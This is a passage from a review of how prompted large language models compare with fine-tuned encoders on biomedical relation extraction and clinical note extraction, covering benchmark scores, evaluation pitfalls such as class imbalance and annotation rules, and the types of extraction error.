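Prompted models appear to beat encoders easily in one test. Creangă, Marchitan and Dinu (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction*, used SNPPhenA, a corpus about whether small variations in DNA are linked to particular traits or diseases. The system receives a sentence, a variant and a trait, and labels the link as positive, negative or neutral. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, reached a macro F1 of 0.89 with few-shot prompting, and Gemini 2.0 Pro reached 0.86. The encoders that Creangă and colleagues fine-tuned scored between 0.52 and 0.63.

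A lack of training data alone does not seem to explain the low scores, because earlier encoders trained on the same corpus did well. Only 483 sentences in the corpus mention both a variant and a trait, while ChemProt and DDI2013 each have about 19,000 training examples. Yet Creangă and colleagues list published scores of 0.85 for DeBERTa v3, 0.87 for a PubMedBERT system and 0.88 for a BioBERT system, compared with 0.56 for their own DeBERTa v3.

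Weak baselines are probably the main reason o1 beat the encoders that Creangă and colleagues trained. The team used only general-purpose encoders and kept most of each model's weights fixed during training. They also describe a final layer for two-way classification, although the task has three labels. o1 leads the best published encoder by only 0.01, which is not a meaningful difference on a test this small.

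The second task is better evidence for prompting. When judging the link from a whole abstract, o1 scored 0.82 and the best published encoder scored 0.645. Evidence in an abstract can be spread over several sentences, which a large model may handle better.

The three labels in SNPPhenA are also unusually easy to explain, and the prompt defines them in a few sentences. Every question is about a pair that the annotators chose to label, whereas in most relation corpora the majority of pairs are unrelated and the system has to identify them as unrelated.

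Ming, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR-RE*, tested GPT-5 on ChemProt after removing every pair with no relation. With no examples, it reached a macro F1 of 0.924. Hou and colleagues tested the same model on the full corpus, where it reached only 0.616. The prompts also differed, but the missing pairs are probably the main reason for the gap. GPT-5 is good at naming a relation that is known to exist but much worse at telling whether one exists, and building a database from papers requires both.

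Ming and colleagues' results on DDI2013 also need careful interpretation because they counted "no relation" as a class, which makes micro F1 the same as accuracy. About 83% of the pairs in the corpus are unrelated, so a program that always answered "no relation" would score about 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.769 with a plain prompt, 0.841 when the prompt included similar labelled examples, and 0.881 when a further step also rejected likely false positives.

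Ming and colleagues compare that last figure with a published 0.878 for a fine-tuned system, but the two are comparable only if the other team also counted the "no relation" class. Macro F1 is more informative here. GPT-5's macro F1 rose from 0.595 to 0.706 over the same steps, and the best fine-tuned system in Ming and colleagues' comparison scored 0.768.

This also casts some doubt on GPT-4o's score of 0.787 on DDI2013, which appears to match the specialised system. GPT-4 scored 0.33 on the same test, and GPT-5 scored less than GPT-4o. Ming and colleagues' more elaborate method, with a newer model, fell well short of 0.787. Hou and colleagues suggest that results on relations depend heavily on the labels and on how closely a model follows the prompt. It would be worth repeating the test before relying on the figure.

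GPT-5 came closer to the fine-tuned system's score on a third corpus, SemRepGS, which has 22 types of relation between biomedical concepts. It reached a micro F1 of 0.654 with a plain prompt and 0.676 with the full method, against 0.702 for the fine-tuned system. Ming and colleagues left the "no relation" class out of the score. The full method needs no fine-tuning, but it needs labelled data, both for the examples and to learn which false alarms are typical.

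*Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Mraz, Curk and Zupan, 2026) compares prompted open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families with a fine-tuned PubMedBERT on BioREDirect, a corpus of PubMed abstracts in which relations can span several sentences. The best prompted micro F1 was 0.44, below PubMedBERT's 0.56, but prompting had the higher macro F1, at 0.45 against 0.38.

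Gemma 4's lead on the macro average depends on only 13 of the 6,036 relations in the test set. These 13 are of a type called Conversion, in which one chemical turns into another. Gemma 4 scored 0.69 on them and the encoder scored zero. On average across the other six types in the test set, the encoder leads by 0.54 to 0.49. The result supports the narrower claim that a model that can read a definition may handle a relation type too rare for an encoder to learn.

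### Do the tests punish models for not knowing the rules?

Each corpus has its own rules about what to mark, and a fine-tuned encoder learns them from thousands of examples. A prompted model gets only a short description and perhaps a few examples, so its errors may be reasonable answers that break rules that weren't in the prompt. Chen and colleagues partly accept this objection, writing that current datasets and evaluation methods suit supervised systems and may be unfair to large language models.

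Annotation rules can be hard to guess. The guidelines for DrugProt, a larger successor to the ChemProt corpus, exclude general chemical concepts, proteins and lipids from the chemicals to be annotated (*Overview of DrugProt task at BioCreative VII*). A model that marked a lipid as a chemical would therefore lose precision, even though a chemist would accept the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Guideline-Augmented Multi-Agent Framework for Schema-as-Code Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* that even well-chosen examples leave the boundaries and scope of each type unclear. Their system infers explicit rules from the training data and checks them against the labels before using them.

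Human annotators also struggle with annotation guidelines. *A Domain-Specific Curated Benchmark for Entity and Document-Level Relation Extraction* (2026) describes how a corpus on links between the gut and the brain was built. When reviewers corrected the entity labels, about a third of their edits fixed boundaries, another third fixed types, and the rest removed mentions too generic for the guidelines. Agreement on relations was only 0.17, largely because annotators had not followed the guidelines.

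Relaxed match seems to remove most of the gap on MTSamples, as it would if unfamiliar boundaries were the main problem. GPT-4o was 0.19 behind the best encoder under exact match in Ye and Mitchell's study, while GPT-4 was only 0.04 behind under relaxed match in the prompt-engineering study by Hu and colleagues, described in the previous section. On VAERS the corresponding gaps were 0.10 and 0.07. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts, encoders and versions of GPT-4.

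Encoders also score higher under relaxed match. Elvas and Carvalho report that BioClinicalBERT scored 0.785 on MTSamples under exact match and 0.901 under relaxed match. The gain for prompted models varies a lot. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* reports a rise from 0.733 under exact match to 0.833 under relaxed match for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.667 to 0.815 for GPT-4.1, and from 0.478 to 0.751 for Qwen 3. Weaker models may locate an entity roughly but have more trouble identifying its exact boundaries.

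*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) reports that adding a disease corpus's annotation guidelines to the prompt raised exact F1 from 0.36 to 0.58. F1 reached 0.70 on specific diseases, the category with the clearest guidelines. Despite the improvement, these scores are well below what encoders usually achieve on diseases.

Fine-tuning conveys the annotation rules more fully than prompting does. Llama 2 13B is a much weaker model than GPT-4, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.868 on NCBI Disease, against 0.639 for prompted GPT-4. It presumably did not know more about diseases, but it had been trained on these annotators' labels.

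Rules that annotators do not write down, or do not follow, are harder to convey in a prompt. Almost half of the relations in BioREDirect have the label "Association", which is meant for links with no clear mechanism. Gemma 4 scored 0.20 to 0.29 on this label, depending on the set-up, while PubMedBERT scored 0.54. The prompt described each relation type based on the annotation guidelines, but Gemma often chose a more specific label.

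Some of Gemma's answers look better than the official ones. Mraz and colleagues show an abstract stating that "SNHG15 was found to bind to miR-18a", a pair the annotators labelled as an association even though the corpus has a "Bind" label. In other cases, Gemma mistakenly read a mechanism into a loose statement. The vague "association" label explains much of PubMedBERT's lead but not all of it, as PubMedBERT was also ahead by 0.08 and 0.05 on the next two most common types.

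In a similar case, Creangă and colleagues asked models to grade positive links in SNPPhenA as weak, moderate or strong, which depends on where the annotators set the boundaries between grades. With few-shot prompting, o1 scored 0.38 and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 0.34. After fine-tuning, Gemini scored 0.60.

Encoders learn one corpus's annotation rules so well that they can do badly on another. BioMedBERT scored 0.933 on the chemicals in BC5CDR but only 0.742 on those in NLM-Chem, which it had not seen in training, mostly because it missed over a third of them. NLM-Chem consists of full articles instead of abstracts, which probably accounts for part of the drop. On genes, the encoder's score fell by only about 0.03 on an unseen corpus. Chen, Su and Sun did not test a prompted model on either unseen corpus. That would have been a fairer comparison, because neither system would have learned the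 corpus's rules.

Overall, I would attribute

 much of the gap on entities to unfamiliar rules, though no study has measured their share. The gap on relations owes more to false alarms on unrelated pairs, which are errors under any sensible rules.

Whether unfamiliar rules matter depends on the task. A researcher who wants a rough list of the diseases in a set of papers can ignore most boundary errors. A team adding to an existing database needs new entries to follow the same rules as the old ones, so it would have to write those rules into the prompt or train a model on its own labels.

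### Unseen text and newer models

Another possible bias favours the prompted models, which may have seen the test answers during training because these corpora have been public for years. Ming and colleagues checked their method on 100 articles published in 2026, after the end of GPT-5's training data. A team member who had helped to annotate SemRepGS judged 500 of the relations it found and rated 69% correct. Precision on SemRepGS was 58%, so there is no sign that precision drops sharply on unseen text. But the new test used a different tool to mark the entities, relied on a single judge and could not measure how many relations the method missed.

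GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and no published test appears to cover GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 on these corpora. The nearest evidence for newer commercial models comes from an easier task. *Decoding Complications*, from November 2026, tested models on sorting short free-text entries in a stroke registry into 89 categories, without marking spans. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.889, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.885 and the open model Qwen 3.5 27B 0.872. A revised prompt raised GPT-5.4's F1 to 0.924, with recall up from 0.833 to 0.929 and precision down from 0.953 to 0.919. The same revision raised Qwen's F1 to 0.910, above GPT-5.4's score with the original prompt.

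## Accuracy on hospital records

Prompted models score much higher in studies of hospital records than on the tests in the previous section, mostly because the questions and the scoring are different. In the hospital studies, the models usually have to give one answer per patient or document, such as whether the patient has diabetes, and they often answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 scored only 0.691 when it had to mark disease names in abstracts. The main studies below compare prompted models with doctors or with each other, not with a fine-tuned encoder, so they don't show whether prompted models or fine-tuned encoders are better.

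### Why one answer per patient scores higher

A model that would extract "diabetes" instead of "type 2 diabetes" can still answer correctly that the patient has diabetes, because a yes-or-no question doesn't require it to extract the exact words from the record.

Repetition also helps, because a question about the patient needs only one mention of a disease, while a span-level test counts every mention. If a note mentions a disease three times and a model finds each mention with a probability of 0.7, its span-level recall is 0.70, but its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.3³, or 0.97. The real gain is smaller, because a model that does not recognize an abbreviation will probably miss it every time. Repetition can also reduce accuracy, since one misread mention in a long record is enough to produce a false "yes".

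Absent conditions have the biggest effect on accuracy. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, asked 46 models whether each of 29 conditions was present in each of 380 notes from two American hospitals. Adding up their counts shows that the condition was present in 1,666 of the 11,020 cases (15%), so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 85% of the time.

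Consistency also depends on which answers the model may give. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* asked GPT-5.4 nano the same questions in three differently worded prompts, allowing "yes", "no" and "not documented" as answers. In 68.6% of the disagreements, one prompt led to "no" and another to "not documented". Only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". Merging "no" with "not documented" raised the full GPT-5.4 model's agreement between prompts from a kappa of 0.68 to 0.91 (kappa corrects agreement for chance, and 1 is perfect). A test that accepts only yes or no therefore hides most of this inconsistency. The study had no human reference answers, so it measured consistency, not accuracy.

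Some tests also leave out the items that a model failed to find. The whole-note test in *Clinical Intent Extraction* did this, and models named the type of a clinician's intention correctly in 94 to 97% of cases. When they were given the passages, they were correct for 85 to 91%. The whole-note scores were probably higher because the intentions that models found were the clearer ones.

### Why accuracy misleads for rare findings

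Clinical studies often report sensitivity (another name for recall) and positive predictive value (PPV, another name for precision). Specificity is the share of patients without a condition for whom the system correctly answers "no". Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 (5%) have a condition. The table compares a program that always answers "no" with a model that finds 45 of the 50 but also wrongly flags 57 other patients.

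| Measure | Always "no" | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0.90 |
| PPV | undefined | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.59 |

The useless program has higher accuracy than the model. The other measures show that the model is useful, but also that more than half of the patients it flags do not have the condition.

The same thing happens with real notes. In the test by Mukherjee and colleagues, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall of 66.7%, a precision of 78.8% and an F1 of 72.2%. These figures imply an accuracy of about 92%, only seven points higher than always answering "no" would give. The smallest Qwen 1.5 model had a recall of 100% and a precision of 15.1%, the same as always answering "yes" would give.

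Only nine of the 380 notes were positive for drug abuse, so always answering "no" would be 97.6% accurate. The average F1 on this condition was 12% for Llama models, 18% for Qwen models and 77% for Claude models. The Llama and Qwen averages include some very small models, and even Claude's score is uncertain because there were so few positive notes (95% interval 52% to 90%). Llama and Qwen models did best on hypertension, which was present in half of the notes, with average F1 scores of 77% and 80%. Claude and GPT models both scored 93% on hypertension and 100% on HIV infection, although only 12 notes were positive for HIV.

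An overall F1 of about 70% is low for a field-level test, and the labels may be part of the reason. A medical student labelled the notes from one hospital and a first-year radiology resident labelled those from the other. A senior radiologist spot-checked their work, but nobody labelled any note twice. Some conditions could only be inferred from drugs or test results, and the prompt did not say whether past illnesses counted.

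### MIMIC-Note-Extract

Schwethelm and colleagues, whose tables were compared with MIMIC's existing data in the first section, worked on a much larger scale. They started with 331,793 discharge summaries and kept 300,720 after removing irregular ones. A program then split each summary into sections by its headings. De-identification had blanked out parts of some headings, so the program also used the usual order of the sections to identify them.

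The team used the simplest method that worked for each of 16 sections. Rules extracted the patient's sex, the hospital service and the discharge destination. Three narrative sections, such as the account of the hospital stay, remained as plain text. In five sections, rules handled the simple cases and a Gemini model handled the rest. A Gemini model processed the other five sections in full. Software forced the output into a fixed format and checked it for inconsistencies, such as a "normal" examination with abnormal findings. When a check failed, the software prompted the model again. Model fees came to 1,894.61 euros, or about 0.6 cents a summary.

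The three doctors checked the tables for 171 patients per section, and a second doctor independently reviewed 50 of these. They made 13,744 judgments, each about a single item, such as one drug or one past illness.

| Section | Cases handled by rules | Accuracy per item | Patients with no error in the section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 99.1% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Medications on admission | none | 99.3% | 95.4% |
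| Major procedures | 20.0% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Chief complaint | 61.2% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Discharge condition | 72.2% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Discharge medications | none | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| Discharge diagnosis | 27.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Past medical history | none | 95.2% | 72.8% |
| Physical examination | none | 95.2% | 80.7% |
| Pertinent results | none | 92.2% | 89.5% |

Accuracy here is the number of correct items divided by all correct, wrong and missed items, so absent findings cannot inflate it. The average medical history has about 12 items, so an error rate of one in twenty leaves a mistake in more than a quarter of histories. Per-item accuracy suits researchers counting a disease across the dataset, but the last column is more useful to anyone who relies on a complete history or drug list for each patient.

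The doctors did not review the rules' output, so the 99.8% for allergies seems to apply only to the 0.9% of allergy sections that went to a model. These were probably the longer and harder lists, so the result is still encouraging.

The accuracy figures also exclude items that a doctor marked as ambiguous, which made up 24% of the judgments on discharge medications. Most of these came from notes that gave no strength for a drug. One doctor marked such items as ambiguous while the others approved them, but all the doctors agreed that the model had extracted everything in the text, so excluding these items seems fair.

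MIMIC's own tables provide a check that does not depend on the reviewers. The patient's sex matched in 99.96% of summaries and the hospital service in 99.16%, though rules alone produced both fields. For medications on admission, 74% of the extracted drugs also appeared in the list that emergency staff had recorded for the same patient, but this figure does not measure accuracy because the two lists differ in timing and completeness.

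### Missed cases and false alarms in Calgary

Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, ran open models on the notes of 10,659 adults admitted to a hospital in Calgary, Canada, between 2017 and 2022. They compared the answers with a chart review that had recorded the patients' comorbidities, meaning their other illnesses. The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from average scores, and the models' results varied considerably between conditions.

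| Model | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per 100 true cases | Estimated count of patients, relative to the true count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 | 146 | 2.4 times |
| Phi 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 24 | 1.05 times |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 41 | 1.4 times |

The smallest model missed almost no patients with the condition, but three of every five patients it flagged did not have it, according to the chart review. It might be useful as a first filter before a person reads the notes. Phi 4 would give nearly the right number of patients, but only because its misses and false alarms roughly cancel out.

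Mukherjee and colleagues tested two of the same models. Precision was similar to the earlier results, at 0.43 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.75 for Llama 3 70B, but recall was much lower, at 0.71 and 0.67. This may be because their readers counted conditions that the note only implied, through a drug or a test result.

### Lung disease notes at Stanford

Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested 12 models on notes about interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. They asked the models ten yes-or-no questions about the type of disease, its treatment and its progression, using the latest clinic notes of 100 patients at Stanford. Three specialists answered the same questions without seeing the models' answers, then met to agree on a reference answer for each.

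The best models were gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with 97.5% accuracy, and o1, with 97.3%. Seven of the 12 models were statistically indistinguishable from the specialists, who averaged 96.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the worst at 70.2%. Judging by the reported precision and recall, about a third of the correct answers were "yes", so always answering "no" would have scored around 66%. The high scores are therefore more impressive than similar scores for rare conditions.

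Chen, Maddali and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is biased in the specialists' favor, because the specialists were scored against a consensus they had reached themselves.

The prompts probably explain much of the models' success. Simple questions had worked badly, so a specialist added explicit rules and revised them until GPT-4o answered every question correctly on ten separate notes. For example, an emergency room visit did not count as a hospitalization, and the assessment and plan took precedence when two parts of a note disagreed. The specialists answered from the same written rules as the models, an advantage that prompted models rarely get on research corpora. Tuning the prompts on GPT-4o may also have favoured OpenAI's models over Claude 3.7 Sonnet (92.0%) and Gemini 2.0 Pro (90.6%).

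Models were least accurate on whether the patient's respiratory symptoms had progressed, generally scoring 80 to 90%. Doctors often recorded a worse cough in the history and then described the patient as stable in the assessment, partly because they had copied text from earlier visits. The specialists also disagreed more on this question.

The easiest question was whether the patient had sarcoidosis, and almost every model scored close to 100%. But only four of the 100 patients had sarcoidosis as their main classification, so always answering "no" would have scored about 96%.

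Accuracy fell to 91.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 88.0% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b when the team asked for one of seven disease categories instead of yes or no. Some answers listed several possible diagnoses, and the team had to decide which one to count.

### Open-weight and proprietary models

Hospitals can run open-weight models on their own computers without sending patient records to another company. Two further studies compared these models with proprietary ones. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* (Borcard, Calek et al., 2026) tested 17 models on calculating this index, a standard score of a patient's other illnesses, from the German diagnosis lists of 200 orthopedic patients. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (Jesus, Figueiredo et al., 2026) tested five models on extracting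 14 variables from notes at each of two outpatient clinics in Brazil.

| Study | Measure | Best open-weight model | Best proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | F1 | Llama 3.3 70B, 72.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 72.2% |
| Chen, Maddali and colleagues | Accuracy | gpt-oss-120b, 97.5% | o1, 97.3% |
| Borcard and colleagues | Exact score correct | gpt-oss-120b, 78.5% | GPT-4.1 mini, 76% |
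| Jesus and colleagues, cardiology | Balanced accuracy | Qwen 32B, 0.89 | GPT-4o mini, 0.86 |
| Jesus and colleagues, infectious disease | Balanced accuracy | Qwen 32B, 0.91 | GPT-4o mini, 0.90 |

In every test, the best open model scored about the same as the best proprietary one, with differences too small to favour either. The proprietary models are old, though. The newest was GPT-5, which scored 74.5% in the German test, and GPT-4o mini was a budget model even at release. None of these studies covers GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

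Larger models do better, but only up to a point. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 open models on radiology and pathology reports from three countries. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters averaged 0.57, while small, medium and large models scored 0.77, 0.77 and 0.78. Models specialised for medicine scored 0.73, so medical training gave no advantage. Splitting the task into a series of smaller questions improved on zero-shot prompting by 13% on average, a much bigger gain than moving from a small model to a large one.

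### Notes in other languages

Spaanderman and colleagues provide the closest comparison between languages, because they extracted the same facts about soft-tissue tumours from 300 English and 327 Dutch reports. The best model scored 0.76 in English and 0.70 in Dutch. The two human annotators also agreed less in Dutch (0.68 versus 0.73 in English), so the Dutch reports may have been harder to interpret.

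The best models also seem to beat the human annotators here, but the comparison favours the models. The researchers scored each model against the final consensus and the annotators against each other. They also picked the best of 90 combinations of model and prompt using the same reports on which they scored it.

In the German study, accuracy was much lower for sicker patients. Borcard and colleagues grouped patients by a standard anesthetic risk class, from I (healthy) to IV (severe, life-threatening disease). GPT-5 gave the exact score for 98% of class I patients but only 46% of class IV patients. Healthy patients have almost nothing to extract, so the problem of absent findings applies here too. A model also has more chances to get the total wrong when a patient has many illnesses. The human raters agreed less on class IV patients too.

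Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, used Llama 3.1 8B to fill in 61 fields about prostate cancer from German radiotherapy notes. It matched the reference on 83.8% of fields for ten test patients, and the 70B version did no better, at 80%. Accuracy again varied widely between fields. In the development data, the model scored 100% on the study site, which was the same for every patient, and 17% on one date.

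In the Brazilian notes, local shorthand caused some errors. One note contained "nega DM" ("denies diabetes"), but the patient was taking metformin and had a blood sugar result consistent with diabetes. Two of the five models answered that the patient was not diabetic, which Jesus and colleagues counted as wrong. Their sample included extra patients so that each variable had at least 20 positive and 20 negative cases. That makes sensitivity easier to measure, but precision would probably be lower in a clinic where a condition is rare.

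Accuracy can also fall as records get longer. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) sorted records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens into four groups by length. Between the shortest and longest groups, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.8% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 61.3% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The groups also contained different patients and questions, so length may not be the only cause.

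Language models do not always outperform much older methods. A study by Montesi and co-authors at the University of Bologna extracted comorbidities from Italian emergency records, which are full of abbreviations and clinical slang. On 200 records labelled by emergency staff, hand-written rules had higher recall and F1 than the language models.

### Who had seen the model's answers

Reviewers who start from a model's output may overlook what it left out, so it matters whether they set the reference standard before or after seeing that output.

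| Study | Source of the reference answers | Had they seen model output? |
|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues | Chart review of 10,659 patients | No |
| Chen, Maddali and colleagues | Consensus of three specialists | No |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | One reader per note | Apparently not |
| Spaanderman and colleagues | One to nine annotators, depending on the disease | Apparently not |
| Borcard and colleagues | Consensus of three raters | Not for the scores, but yes for a later review of errors |
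| Jesus and colleagues | Trained reviewers, with later corrections | Yes, for the corrections |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Three doctors checking the extracted tables | Yes |

Jesus and colleagues corrected their reference answers after examining cases where the models disagreed with them. This fixes real mistakes but probably raises the scores, because nobody rechecks cases where the model and the reference share a mistake. In *LLM and CQL computable phenotypes for myocarditis*, part of a US Food and Drug Administration safety programme, an independent clinician and an epidemiologist corrected 23 reference answers. The team also calculated the scores with the original answers, which is a way to check how much the corrections changed the scores.

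Independent reference answers have the opposite problem, since a model's correct answer can be marked wrong. When Borcard and colleagues reviewed the 51 patients on whom GPT-5 and the human consensus disagreed, they sided with GPT-5 on 17 and with the humans on 22. The diagnosis lists were too unclear to decide the other 12. The reviewers knew which score came from the model, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

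Routine data can be even less reliable. Nachbar and colleagues found that about 7.5% of the entries for their test patients needed correction. They also examined 24 patients whose reference data had no date for a baseline assessment of daily functioning. The notes contained the assessment for 23 of these patients, and the model had extracted the correct date for 14 of them, all of which had been counted as errors.

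## The kinds of error and how often they occur

Extraction systems miss entities, mark things that are not entities, and find the right passage but record it incorrectly. An F1 score combines these errors into one number, so the most informative studies classify the errors by type.

Chen and colleagues counted the errors that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 13B, which are now several generations old, made on the 960 disease mentions in the NCBI Disease test set. A fine-tuned BioBERT marked 863 mentions (90%) exactly as the annotators had, missed 97 and returned 111 wrong entities. The best prompted model marked 512 (53%) exactly. LLaMA 2 found 148 with no example in the prompt and 449 with one, but the example also led to more wrong entities and boundary errors. Adding an example did not change the GPT models' errors.

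In a newer and more detailed breakdown, Ye and Mitchell ran five prompted models on MedMentions, the corpus of abstracts with 21 types of concept, and sorted the errors into five types. The test set contains 39,201 annotated entities.

| Model | Exactly right | Missed | Spurious | Wrong boundary | Wrong type | Several entities merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9,482 | 20,254 | 2,821 | 3,321 | 2,324 | 2,449 |
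| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,139 | 20,281 | 4,488 | 4,280 | 4,096 | 813 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12,797 | 16,935 | 5,536 | 4,422 | 3,934 | 1,110 |
| GPT-4o | 19,885 | 5,651 | 9,855 | 5,657 | 4,137 | 2,539 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 20,609 | 8,178 | 8,596 | 6,416 | 4,047 | 1,260 |

### Missed and spurious entities

Phi-4, Llama and Gemma missed 43% to 52% of the entity mentions, and these misses made up more than half of their errors. Ye and Mitchell tried prompting these models to mark more entities, with little effect. GPT-4o and Mistral marked about as many entities as the annotators had, and their most common error was marking a spurious entity, which made up 35% of GPT-4o's errors and 30% of Mistral's. A typical spurious entity is "P2X3" marked as a chemical in a phrase about the P2X3 receptor.

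The examples in the prompt partly determine whether a model marks too many entities or too few. Ye and Mitchell replaced the human labels in Mistral's examples with labels from Gemma, which had left out many entities. When the share of wrong example labels rose from 10% to 60%, Mistral's precision rose from 0.470 to 0.557 and its recall fell from 0.497 to 0.400. The test used only 40 abstracts and a single run, but it suggests that a model copies how densely the examples are marked. If so, a team whose annotators skip entities would get a model that skips them too.

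Some entities counted as spurious are correct but missing from the human reference. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, from May 2026, tested GPT-5.2 on 100 neurology notes, asking which of a set of clinical categories applied to each patient. The model missed 22 labels in the human reference and added 83 that were not there. On review, 45 of the additions were probably valid. The other 38 included errors from misreading negation, treating a past problem as current, and guessing a condition from a drug.

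The effect was even larger in *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction*, a September 2026 study in which the open model Qwen2.5 linked diseases and symptoms to dates in French notes. Its precision for rare diseases rose from 0.53 under exact match to 0.85 after people checked the answers, because the model had often paraphrased correctly or found links that the annotators had not marked.

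Omissions are the most common error when models extract data from research papers. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* tested older models on papers for systematic reviews. Missing values made up 67% of GPT-4o's errors on background data and 83% on outcome data, while fabricated values made up 2.7% and 4.5%.

Newer models still leave things out. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (August 2026), four models answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 gave 67 answers that omitted something the experts had included, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano gave 66. Many of the omissions were minor differences in focus, but those on questions about study methods were more significant. Models also miss entities when their output stops at a length limit, as in the Japanese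 study described earlier.

### Wrong boundaries

A boundary error is an entity marked with too many or too few words. In one example from *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, a model returned "Amlodipine 5mg" where the annotators had marked only the drug name. Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to merge separate findings, such as the interval, duration and amount of a patient's menstruation, into one entity. Strict scoring counts the merged entity as wrong and each separate finding as missed.

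Studies disagree about whether encoders or large language models make more boundary errors. Ye and Mitchell found that boundary errors were a larger share of all errors for the encoder BioLinkBERT than for GPT-4o or Mistral. They attribute this to encoders labelling text token by token, so that a single wrong tag at the edge of a phrase moves its boundary. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, trained an encoder and several Llama models on notes from three sources, and report that the encoder made fewer boundary errors.

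The two studies measured different things. Ye and Mitchell compared what share of each model's errors was of each type. BioLinkBERT made fewer errors than GPT-4o overall, so boundary errors can be a larger share of its total without being more numerous. Ye and Mitchell also prompted their large models, whereas Hu, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, which taught the Llama models where the annotators put their boundaries.

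The scores that Hu, Zuo and colleagues report also cast doubt on their own conclusion. If a system often finds the right entity with the wrong boundaries, its F1 should rise a lot when scoring changes from exact to relaxed match. The encoder's F1 rose by more than that of Llama 3 70B on all four of their test sets:

| Source of notes | Encoder, exact to relaxed F1 | Llama 3 70B, exact to relaxed F1 |
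|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 0.921 to 0.957 | 0.932 to 0.964 |
| MTSamples | 0.833 to 0.910 | 0.876 to 0.934 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.810 to 0.911 | 0.855 to 0.939 |
| i2b2 (not used in training) | 0.798 to 0.896 | 0.872 to 0.932 |

The evidence therefore suggests that fine-tuned large models identify boundaries better than encoders, though the difference is small when training data is plentiful, as it was for UT Physicians. These results are weak evidence about prompted models, which have not learned the annotators' rules.

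The older figures are also inconclusive. Chen and colleagues count 269 boundary errors for BioBERT on NCBI Disease, but BioBERT returned only 111 wrong entities in total, including those with the wrong boundaries. The 269 must have been counted differently.

### Wrong types and wrong relations

Type errors become more common as the number of types grows. When GPT-4o marked exactly the right words in MedMentions, it chose the wrong one of the 21 types 17% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 29% of the time. Hu, Zuo and colleagues used only four main types (problems, tests, drugs and other treatments) and found few type errors in any model. Some types also overlap. In the Thai study, models sometimes labelled haemoglobin typing as a laboratory test and sometimes as a procedure, and a doctor might accept either.

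A relation error can be a missing link, a wrong label or a link between two unrelated things. If a note lists metformin 500 mg and lisinopril 10 mg, a system might attach the 10 mg to the metformin. As described earlier, GPT-5 was good at naming relations already known to exist but worse at determining whether a relation existed.

Encoders can have the same weakness. Hu, Zuo and colleagues marked an entity such as a drug and asked each system to find its details, such as the dose, the body location or a negation. The table gives the numbers of links per 100 true links, calculated from their exact-match precision and recall.

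| Source of notes | Encoder: true links found | Encoder: false links | Llama 3 70B: true links found | Llama 3 70B: false links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 95 | 16 | 95 | 8 |
| MTSamples | 82 | 61 | 82 | 24 |
| MIMIC-III | 84 | 24 | 82 | 9 |
| i2b2 (not used in training) | 77 | 41 | 73 | 23 |

The encoder found as many true links as the fine-tuned Llama model, or slightly more, but it also produced about two to three times as many false ones. It did worst on MTSamples, which supplied only 96 of the 1,413 training documents. Links with the wrong boundaries also count as false here, so both models linked unrelated pairs less often than they produced false links.

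### Lost attributes

A system that ignored attributes would record many things that are not true of the patient. In a sample of hospital notes from MIMIC, Stinard found that 15.7% of mentions did not describe a current, definite fact. Most of these were negated (11.2% of all mentions), and the rest were mainly possible (2.4%) or in the past (1.8%). The share in the i2b2 test set is almost a third, so the error rate from ignoring attributes depends on the notes.

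Kocaman and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o labels medical problems on i2b2. Annotators have already marked each problem, and the model classifies it as present, absent, possible, hypothetical or belonging to someone other than the patient. The table gives F1 for each label.

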